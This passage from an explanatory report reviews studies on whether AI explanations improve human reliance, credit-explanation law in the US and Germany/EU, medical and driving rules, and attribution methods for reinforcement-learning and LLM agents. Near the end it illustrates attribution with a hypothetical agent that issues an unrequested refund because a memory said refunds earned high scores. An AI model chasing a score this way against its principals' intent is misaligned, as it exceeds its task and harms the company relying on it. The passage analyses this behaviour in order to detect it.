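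Seeing the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy but left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence without improving accuracy. In a further analysis of 206 decisions, participants answered correctly 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly after the explanation, from 64.8% to 62.0%.

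With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The explanation also always came last, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time. A comparison group that saw the puzzle a third time without an explanation would have shown whether it did.

A second experiment tested heat maps and text separately. Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 students to five groups of 20 and gave them ten hard puzzles. The AI answered six correctly, so a student who always copied it would have scored 60%. Students without AI scored 24.6%. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and neither the heat map nor the text improved scores significantly over the AI's answer alone.

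The heat map was a form of perturbation saliency. Such a map can show which shapes mattered, but the answer depends on a rule connecting the panels, which the student still has to work out.

Students who saw the text accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The difference in corrections fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference in acceptance fell well short. The differences are still large enough to justify a bigger experiment, since the text may have made errors harder to notice.

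### What passengers want to hear

A passenger in a driverless car usually has no recommendation to accept or reject, so driving researchers often measure comfort, trust or preference instead. These measures can matter to a company that wants people to use its cars, but they do not show whether people rely on the cars appropriately.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniDrive*, asked 25 licensed drivers to compare written explanations from two models in 30 difficult scenes. The drivers said they would trust the new model's explanation more in their own car in 82.0% of comparisons, and found it more useful in 74.7%. This is strong evidence that they preferred the new model's explanations, but they did not have to spot mistakes. In one scene described in the paper, the new model warned about a parked vehicle but overlooked a pedestrian in the car's lane.

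Even a correct explanation can annoy people. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in a simulated driverless car, where they sometimes watched the road and sometimes used a phone. In one version, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. Passengers rated each version on scales from 1 to 7.

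| Average rating | Announced everything | Spoke selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Selective speech was less disruptive and didn't change average trust, but passengers found it less useful. Most of that loss came from the times the car stayed silent, since delayed messages kept their usefulness. When a pedestrian crossed in front of passengers who were already watching the road, the usefulness rating was 4.71 if the car spoke and 2.39 if it didn't.

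Passengers were also divided, even though the average did not change. Those who already trusted automated cars tended to trust the selective version more, while those with less initial trust tended to favour constant announcements. One passenger wanted to hear about an emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too".

That inference is reasonable only if the message depends on what the car has detected. The experiment played recorded messages that followed a script, and tests of driving VLAs have shown that even text from a real driving model may not determine its actions.

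Hamid and colleagues report that in earlier studies, people's views of automated cars depended partly on whether the explanation was correct, how risky the drive seemed and how difficult the driving was. Their own experiment included no incorrect messages, so it cannot show whether passengers would notice one.

### Reasons a person can check

The best evidence for explanations comes from a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI again answered six of the ten correctly.

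| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Reasons written by an LLM | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the LLM's reasons accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they relied on it more appropriately. They were the only group to score above the LLM's own 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

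A likely reason is that checking the text took less effort than solving the problem. A student can compare each step of an argument with the question and notice where it goes wrong, even if she would not have found the answer herself. In the visual puzzles, students had to turn a description back into shapes and positions before they could check it. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference as one explanation, but the two experiments also used different AI models and kinds of question, so the cause remains uncertain.

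The LSAT result does not easily apply to attribution. The text helped because it contained an argument that students could judge on its merits, whether or not that argument had produced the model's answer. A list of the most influential words in the question would have given them no argument to check.

Heat maps have done little for doctors, perhaps because they take so much effort to check. A radiologist who sees a highlighted region still has to examine it and the rest of the scan, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis. An attribution for a loan decision could be easier to check. If it assigns 16 points to missed payments, a loan officer can look up the payment record to see whether it is correct. She would catch errors in the data this way, but she might still miss a fault in how the model uses correct data.

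### Deciding before seeing the advice

People might also use advice better if they commit to their own answer first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and written explanations from two AI teammates before making a final choice.

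The teams of people and AI agents did better than either did alone. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players also improved with practice, and the share of inaccurate answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds.

But the players tended to trust the wrong signs, responding more to quotations and superficial similarity to the question than to coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, which predicted that an AI was right. Deciding first also made some mistakes harder to correct. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

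The explanations in the tournament came from different AI agents and varied in many ways, so those that cited clues may have helped because they came with better answers. Every team also answered first, so we can't tell from the tournament what answering first contributed.

In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues likewise found that students who were surer of their own answer were less willing to adopt a conflicting one. They adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. This resistance helps when the AI is wrong, but it also leads people to reject correct answers. A hospital that made doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the model's output would therefore need to check that they accepted fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer correct ones.

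### Showing where a system fails

Another approach is to tell people when the system is likely to be wrong, instead of which features it used. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people recruited online to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right in 80% of cases. Each participant made 40 judgements and learned after every one whether it was right.

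| Help given | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To estimate the model's accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to group cases by how often the model got them wrong. People shown either this estimate or the model's confidence score did significantly better than people given no help. The best group averaged 33 correct answers out of 40, one more than a person would get by always copying the model.

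The additional information helped people reject wrong predictions when it indicated that the model was uncertain. But the study also deliberately included wrong predictions for which the model seemed confident, and people shown the additional information followed these more often than people who saw only the prediction. Such information therefore helps people rely on a model appropriately only to the extent that it is accurate. The groups made different decisions, but their answers to a questionnaire about the model, which included a question on trust, did not differ significantly.

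A system can also use such information to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues used the results of their second puzzle experiment to calculate how accurate the answers would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever one option was much more probable than the next, and the student's answer had stood otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. Because the calculation used existing answers, a study with new students would have to confirm the result.

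### Weighing the experiments together

Individual experiments exist to support almost any conclusion, so reviews are a better guide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no statistically detectable difference to their combined performance.

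This is the strongest evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. Some explanations could still help, because an average may include both helpful and harmful ones. The experiments also predate the LLM whose reasons helped students with the LSAT questions, and they covered many kinds of explanation besides feature attribution.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Interventions, including explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts give small and large experiments the same weight, so they cannot show how big the effects were. Twenty of the studies used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically answer before they see the advice. The results were still mixed, so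 answering first is evidently not enough by itself to ensure that people rely on advice appropriately.

Nearly all participants in the 22 studies were novices, and only two studies involved people with expertise in the task or in AI. Seven studies concerned education or learning and seven concerned business, but the review provides little evidence about experienced teachers and loan officers. The income experiment resembles a lending decision, but its participants had no training in credit and risked only a small bonus. A loan officer sees thousands of applications and could learn which explanations to distrust, or stop reading the explanations.

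Studies of loan applicants and students need a different design, because these people usually receive a decision instead of choosing whether to follow advice. A useful experiment would measure whether applicants found errors in their records, or whether students who learned why a model expected them to fail went on to pass. A questionnaire about trust in the system would not measure either outcome, and an applicant who trusted a wrong refusal would be worse off than one who challenged it.

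## What the law requires to be explained

Explanation laws protect refused applicants and failed students, among others. The main American and European rules do not require attribution, meaning a number calculated for each input feature, although its supporters often claim that they do. Some rules require reasons, which attribution can help a lender select. In other cases, a counterfactual explanation would be enough, or the developer can offer evidence of safety instead.

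### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires lenders to notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so it is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

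Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if she cannot tell whether hers was too short.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose a lender's points table has two factors and a pass mark of 60:

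| | Payment record | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Average at or just above the pass mark | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | 28 | 80 |

Compared with applicants near the pass mark, one rejected applicant falls short by 6 points on payment record and 16 on credit history. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 22 and 18. The main reason for her rejection is therefore credit history under the first method and payment record under the second, and both methods comply with the law. The letter would list both factors in this case, but if there were 20 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of method could determine which ones she learns about.

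For a points table, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, provided the same group of applicants serves as the reference. American lenders can therefore comply by using a simple form of attribution, though the commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. A model in which factors interact has no separate score for each factor, and the commentary does not explain how to apply the comparison to such a model.

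In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders may not use an algorithm if it is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a footnote, the bureau warned that after-the-fact explanations approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In Circular 2023-03, it stated that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason does not reflect the real one.

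Circulars state policy but do not have the force of law, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. A refused applicant is still entitled to specific and accurate reasons, because that requirement comes from the regulation and its commentary, not from either circular.

### What American bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors are concerned with a different risk, that a bad model causes a bank to lose money or misreport its finances. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, mentions interpretability measures only as an example of how a bank might check whether a model's design is sound. The bank may study the underlying theory, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be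 more practical. A bank could therefore compare its model with another one instead of using attribution.

SR 26-2 also describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and continued monitoring once the model is in use. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

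A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve still expects banks to determine suitable controls for them through their own risk management. If a bank let an LLM agent decide loan applications, the agent would be outside SR 26-2, but the bank would still have to give refused applicants the reasons required by Regulation B, which applies to the lender's decision whatever technology produced it.

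### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Credit agencies used to argue that they only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a company receiving the score relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. *Neuer Schufa-Score* reports that the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

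The second case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

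The Court said, as an example, that it might be enough for the company to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the example is a reason to doubt that European law requires attribution. An attribution might still form part of a sufficient explanation, but a list of numbers alone would leave her to guess what each was measured against and what would have changed the outcome.

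A credit agency cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's.

Some German courts came closer to requiring attribution. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court held on 29 April 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) covers which input data affect a score, how they affect it, and with what weight. A feature attribution would supply much of this information. But this was a first-instance judgment, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since clarified when an agency owes this kind of explanation.

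### The German judgments of 21 October 2026

Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores. It sent them tables of scores, rating levels and repayment probabilities, and referred them to its website. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), the Higher Regional Court in Dresden later ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weighting of the most important criteria.

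The Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside and sent the cases back to Dresden because the court there had not established whether the scores had decisively influenced any company's decision. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the judges nevertheless found SCHUFA's 2023 replies inadequate because the replies did not explain transparently how it had calculated the scores.

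The judges also made it easier for refused customers to prove that a score mattered. A customer usually cannot find out how a bank reached its decision, so she now has to show only that SCHUFA sent the bank a score and that the refusal followed soon after. The court will then presume that the refusal depended heavily on the score, unless SCHUFA produces evidence that casts doubt on this.

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people can obtain the weighting only after a score has harmed them. They can request a copy of their data at any time and find wrong entries in it. But the copy does not show how much each entry affects the score, so they may not know which errors to correct before they apply for a loan.

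### The credit rules from 20 November 2026

A new German law goes further than the rulings on the question of weights. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) adds section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act from 20 November 2026. On request, anyone who produces a credit score must tell the person concerned:

- the personal data and criteria used for the score
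- the relative weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria, that influence the score most
- how informative her particular score is
- the scores produced and who received them.

Of these rules, the second item comes closest to requiring attribution, but it does not define a weight. In the earlier loan model, for example, missed payments add more risk for someone with a short credit history than for someone with a long one. An agency could report the average influence of missed payments across all borrowers, or their contribution to this applicant's score. The third item refers to the "specific" score and the second only to "the" score, which suggests that general weights may be enough, although a court could decide otherwise.

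The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report behind the law, suggests that agencies could explain how informative a score is by giving a Gini coefficient. This coefficient measures how well the score separates people who repay from those who do not, so it is a result of outcome testing rather than an attribution. For credit scores, it is usually twice the AUROC minus 1, so an AUROC of 0.80 gives a coefficient of 0.60. The committee also wants agencies to compare the person's score with scores in other parts of the population.

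Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the new right applies only after a refusal. Reuters reports that no refusal is needed. Hubrig argues that the law follows the GDPR closely and so still requires the score to have been decisive. The wording supports Reuters' reading, because section 37a covers scores produced to decide about a contract and lets the person concerned ask, with no mention of a refusal. But section 37a is also an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions, so a court might apply it only where that ban would apply.

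SCHUFA is already changing its free data copies. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reports that copies for scores calculated from 20 November will include the most heavily weighted criteria and an indicator of how well the score predicts.

The law also bans some inputs, including a person's age, sex, name, address data and bank account transactions. The ban on age could affect SCHUFA's score, since Mondaq lists the consumer's age among the score's 12 criteria. An auditor can enforce such a ban without attribution, by checking the list of inputs.

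The EU directive that this law implements also lets borrowers request human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness using automated processing of personal data. Human intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, a chance for the borrower to give their view, and a review of the decision. The directive does not specify a method of explanation.

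When a lender refuses credit because of an agency's report, it must also tell the applicant, even if she doesn't ask. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), a company's press release, the German version of this rule requires the lender to disclose the result of the enquiry, the database and the categories of data considered. This would help her find a wrong record, but she could not learn from a category such as "payment history" which payment counted or how heavily.

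The committee expects people to contest about 20,000 score-based decisions a year and allows 15 minutes of staff time for each. That may be enough to correct a mistaken record, but it leaves little time to investigate a model.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems for assessing creditworthiness, admitting students and evaluating what they have learned. A person can request an explanation from the organisation that made the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

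Suppose a university rejects an applicant after a model ranks her 412th for 300 places. A feature attribution might show that her mathematics grade lowered her predicted performance. It would not show whether staff had read her application, whether anyone could depart from the ranking, or why the university had chosen predicted grades as its criterion. The first two points are part of the system's role in the procedure, so the university would have to describe how it made the decision as well as how the model produced the ranking.

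Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Borrowers will often rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules instead. Article 86 may matter more to students, particularly if a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions.

Whether Article 86 already applies is less certain. The EU has postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, students can already use Article 86.

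The opposing argument is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were in use before those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. An older admissions model might therefore be exempt even if the right exists now. The literal reading is also awkward because students could already demand an explanation, but the separate duty to tell them that a high-risk system was involved would not apply until December 2027. A university that prepares explanations now does not have to rely on either interpretation.

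### One refusal letter under each regime

Consider again the loan applicant with missed payments and a short credit history, whom the lender automatically refuses because her predicted risk is above its 20% cut-off. Suppose the lender calculated the risk itself, using payment records from a credit agency, and sent her this letter:

> We cannot offer you a loan because your application did not meet our scoring requirements.

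This would not satisfy Regulation B as a statement of reasons. An American lender could write instead:

> We cannot offer you a loan. The principal reasons are your record of missed payments and the length of your credit history.

An attribution of 16 points to missed payments and 8 to the short credit history would support both reasons, but the lender does not have to disclose the numbers, the cut-off or the reference applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to name the credit agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors.

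If a loan officer had refused her after the model placed her in a borderline group, the reasons would have to come from both the model and the officer's assessment, so an attribution of the model's output would give only some of them.

The American letter leaves out something the applicant would want to know, which is that a longer history would not have been enough. Under the GDPR, she could ask for an explanation like this:

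> Our model estimated your risk of default from your payment record and the length of your credit history. You would have received the loan if you had missed no payments, but a longer credit history alone would not have been enough.

The lender can write the last two sentences by changing each input and rerunning the model, but the attribution alone is not enough. The reply follows the EU Court's example, but the Court said only that such information might be sufficient, so a court might still ask the lender for more information about the procedure.

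The other European rules would add to the correspondence:

| Rule | What the applicant learns | Would an attribution provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer credit rules, in the refusal | The result of the agency enquiry, the database and the categories of data; that the assessment was automated and she can ask for a person to review it | No |
| EU consumer credit rules, on request | The logic and risks of the automated assessment, and its effect on the decision | Partly |
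| German section 37a, on request | The data and criteria, the most influential weights, how informative the score is, and who received it | Only the weights, if individual weights are acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 86, on request | The role of the model and the main elements of the decision | Partly |

If the GDPR did not already give the applicant the same right, Article 86 would require the lender to tell her something like "The model's estimate alone determined the refusal, under a limit set by our credit department." For section 37a, the lender might add that her payment record counted about twice as much as her credit history. That ratio comes from the attribution and depends on the reference applicant she is compared with, so the lender should say which reference applicant it used.

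### When clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation

American law on medical software includes something like a duty to explain. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device, so its developer does not need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition for this exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient.

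The FDA revised its nonbinding guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the independent review condition remains because it is in the statute. The agency recommends providing a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and its validation results, along with the relevant patient information.

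Software might recommend a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are weak. If it displays the kidney result and the dosing guideline it followed, a doctor can check both. If an opaque network made the recommendation, an attribution method might rank the kidney result as the most important input. The doctor could check that the result was correct, but not whether the network had combined it properly with the patient's age, weight and other drugs. Attribution can therefore help with independent review, but may not be enough for it. Review is also harder in an emergency, when a doctor may have no time to examine the basis of an alert.

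Opaque software that fails the condition is still legal if its developer has it regulated as a device and gives the FDA the evidence of safety and effectiveness that its level of risk requires. For some products, American law thus lets developers choose between making recommendations reviewable and submitting the product to regulatory scrutiny. Developers of software that analyses medical images do not have this choice, because the exemption excludes such software. Adding a saliency map to a model that reads chest X-rays would not exempt it.

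The condition also does not give patients a right to an explanation. In Europe, Article 86 generally does not cover AI classed as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. Other provisions of the AI Act require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but these provisions have been postponed and do not prescribe attribution either.

### Driving rules ask for recordings and safety cases

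Rules for automated driving mostly concern whether the vehicle is safe and what happened in a crash. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but not to give a reason for each manoeuvre. Because it covers only crashes, it would not have required Waymo to report that one of its cars had illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

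The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) require the manufacturer to show that it has identified and controlled the risks. Engineers often present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer may use attribution to investigate a fault, but it can also rely on simulations, track tests and road tests.

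Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the vehicles must also have a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use the log to establish whether the system was in control and when it began to brake, but not whether it braked for a pedestrian or a shadow.

Authorities can demand more when they suspect a defect. In December 2025, NHTSA used its investigative powers to ask Waymo what had influenced its cars' decisions around school buses. Waymo had to explain this to NHTSA, but these rules give a passenger or a parent at the bus stop no similar right to demand an explanation.

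## Can attribution follow an agent through many steps?

A system that acts repeatedly may respond to something it received much earlier, unlike a credit model that scores one application. An LLM agent might act on a stored memory, a tool's output or a person's message. In one case, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

An agent's actions also change its later inputs. Suppose an LLM agent reads a note, writes a plan to refund a customer, and then issues the refund. If an analyst deletes the note but leaves the plan in the record, the agent will probably still issue the refund, so the note seems to have had no effect. If she instead reruns the agent without the note from the point where it read it, the agent may never write the plan. The first test measures only the note's direct effect on the refund, while the rerun also includes its effect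 through the plan.

### Saliency maps for a game of Pong

Researchers first studied attribution for systems that act in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Greydanus and colleagues applied their perturbation maps to an agent that plays Pong, a table tennis video game. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

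The saliency maps, however, suggested that as the ball approached, the agent's moves depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and this opponent were completely predictable.

Another possible explanation for the maps is that the agent was tracking the ball from memory. The researchers blurred only the current frame, but the agent also had a memory of earlier ones, so blurring the ball might change little even if the ball mattered. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory is important and include preliminary experiments on it. Making the ball's path slightly unpredictable could help distinguish the explanations, because an agent that repeated a fixed series of moves should then miss more often than one that tracked the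 ball.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue for testing such explanations by altering the game. They collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers, all about Atari games, and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable. They list the account of the Pong agent among these claims and record no experiment that tested it. They recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour and form hypotheses, rather than to explain it.

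Greydanus and colleagues had better evidence from agents with a known fault. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's most probable move, and trained agents to rely on this hint. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts recognise these agents. Memory was less of a problem here because the hint was visible in every frame.

### Which chess pieces explain a move

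A chess position contains almost everything a player needs to choose the next move, so a map of the current board can leave out the earlier moves. Puri and colleagues tested their score for the chosen action on chess. In one position, the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moved a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen had no part in the trap, but removing it made White's position much worse whatever the move, so older methods highlighted it. The new score left White's queen out because removing it affected all the moves about equally.

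The researchers then gave 15 puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, with or without a map of the pieces behind the right move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's expected reward | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

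Players who saw either of the older kinds of map did worse than players who saw none, so a poorly chosen measure can be worse than no explanation. The experiment is weaker evidence that the new maps show what Stockfish used. The maps worked as hints to a move already known to be right, and a map of a bad move might have misled players just as effectively.

### Rewards and consequences

Explaining an agent's exact action can also miss the action's purpose. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that avoids an oncoming vehicle by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15. Both actions avoid the collision and earn the same reward. Attribution for the exact figure may highlight details that affect the steering angle but are irrelevant to avoiding the other car.

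Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second agent to mask parts of the image while keeping the original agent's reward the same. The parts that remain visible are those the agent needs to earn the reward. They tested this on Atari games and in a driving simulator. The method requires a known reward for each action, which a game provides but a company's customer-service records may not.

Another approach is to show what would have happened after a different action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) made a simulated car on a highway take its second-choice action and then continue normally for seven steps. Viewers saw this path beside the one the car had chosen. In two experiments, participants had to work out how much each agent valued speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. They did best when they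 saw both the alternative path and the agent's expected reward for each of these aims. This helps people understand the agent's preferences, but it does not identify which input led to the action.

### Explaining a driving agent by its past mistakes

The cause of an action may also lie in training. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) explains a simulated driving agent's decisions by its bad experiences, such as colliding, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

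The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest value. Every 0.2 seconds it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals, based on seven features such as speed and distance to an object. Training changes the table a little after every action. The researchers logged all these updates, so they could replay the log without certain experiences and see exactly how the table would differ. They could also keep an experience but remove its penalty.

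At one junction, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The replay traced this choice to training episode 435, in which accelerating straight ahead had taken the car off the road.

| Training log | Value of "left and brake" minus value of "straight and accelerate" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Episode 435's road departure kept, without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Road departure removed | −1.49 |

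Without that one experience, the agent would have driven straight on. The experience raised the difference by 7.63, and its penalty accounted for 5.66 of this.

The researchers looked for such explanations for 47 decisions made shortly before a failure. The agents that failed had been trained without the bad experiences or without their penalties. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the fully trained agent choose the failing agent's action. In 25 of these, a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the decision, which is expected because each situation has its own entry in the table.

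The bad experiences also mattered for the whole drive. On a 232-metre loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the fully trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When the researchers removed the bad experiences, or only their penalties, from the last stage of training, it reached the goal from none of them. But the bad experiences made up 22% of that stage's updates, and the researchers did not try removing the same number of ordinary ones, so some of the failures may have come from the amount of training removed. The agent's best two actions were also often almost tied, so a small change could reverse its choice.

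The exact replay works only because the agent uses a table. In a neural network, one update can change the agent's response to many situations, so researchers would have to estimate the effect of removing it and check the estimate. The study also covers only one training run. Still, it shows that a developer may need the training log to explain an action, since she could not have found episode 435 from a map of the road.

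### Finding the step, then the sentence

LLM agents leave a written record of messages, tool outputs and plans, which makes their history easier to divide into parts. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a customer who asks for an update on a delayed shipment and an agent that issues a refund the customer did not request. The customer may be pleased, so neither an error message nor a complaint would alert the company. The agent had a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores, and this memory outweighed the customer's question.

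The method gives the model its history one step at a time and calculates the probability of the action it eventually took. If $a$ is the action and $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the steps so far, the score of step $i$ is

$$g_i = \ln p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \ln p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the probabilities in the refund case were as follows:

| Step added | Probability of a refund | Score |
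|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions | 1% | (starting point) |
| Customer's question | 2% | 0.69 |
| Memory of praised refunds | 60% | 3.40 |
| Agent's plan | 80% | 0.29 |

The memory has by far the highest score. The method scores the memory before adding the plan, so the plan cannot mask the memory's influence as it did when the analyst deleted only the note.

The scores sum to 4.38, the full increase in the logarithm of the probability as the probability rose from 1% to 80%. Shapley values also sum to the full change, but they average over all possible orders of the steps, whereas this method uses only the order in which the steps happened. If two steps have an effect only in combination, the later one gets all the credit. If the agent had retrieved the memory before the customer wrote, the customer's question might have received the highest score.

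The method then examines the sentences within the influential step. It adds two quantities for each sentence $s$: the drop in the action's log-probability when the sentence is removed, and the log-probability given the sentence alone minus that given the history up to that step, $C$. The log-probability given $C$ cancels out, leaving

$$\text{score}(s) = \ln p(a \mid s) - \ln p(a \mid C \setminus s),$$

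where $C \setminus s$ is the history without the sentence. If the probability of a refund is 30% given only the sentence about praise, and 3% given everything else, the score is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If the memory also contains the customer's address, removing that might leave the probability at 60%, while the address alone might give 1%. Its score would be −4.09.

### Eight test cases

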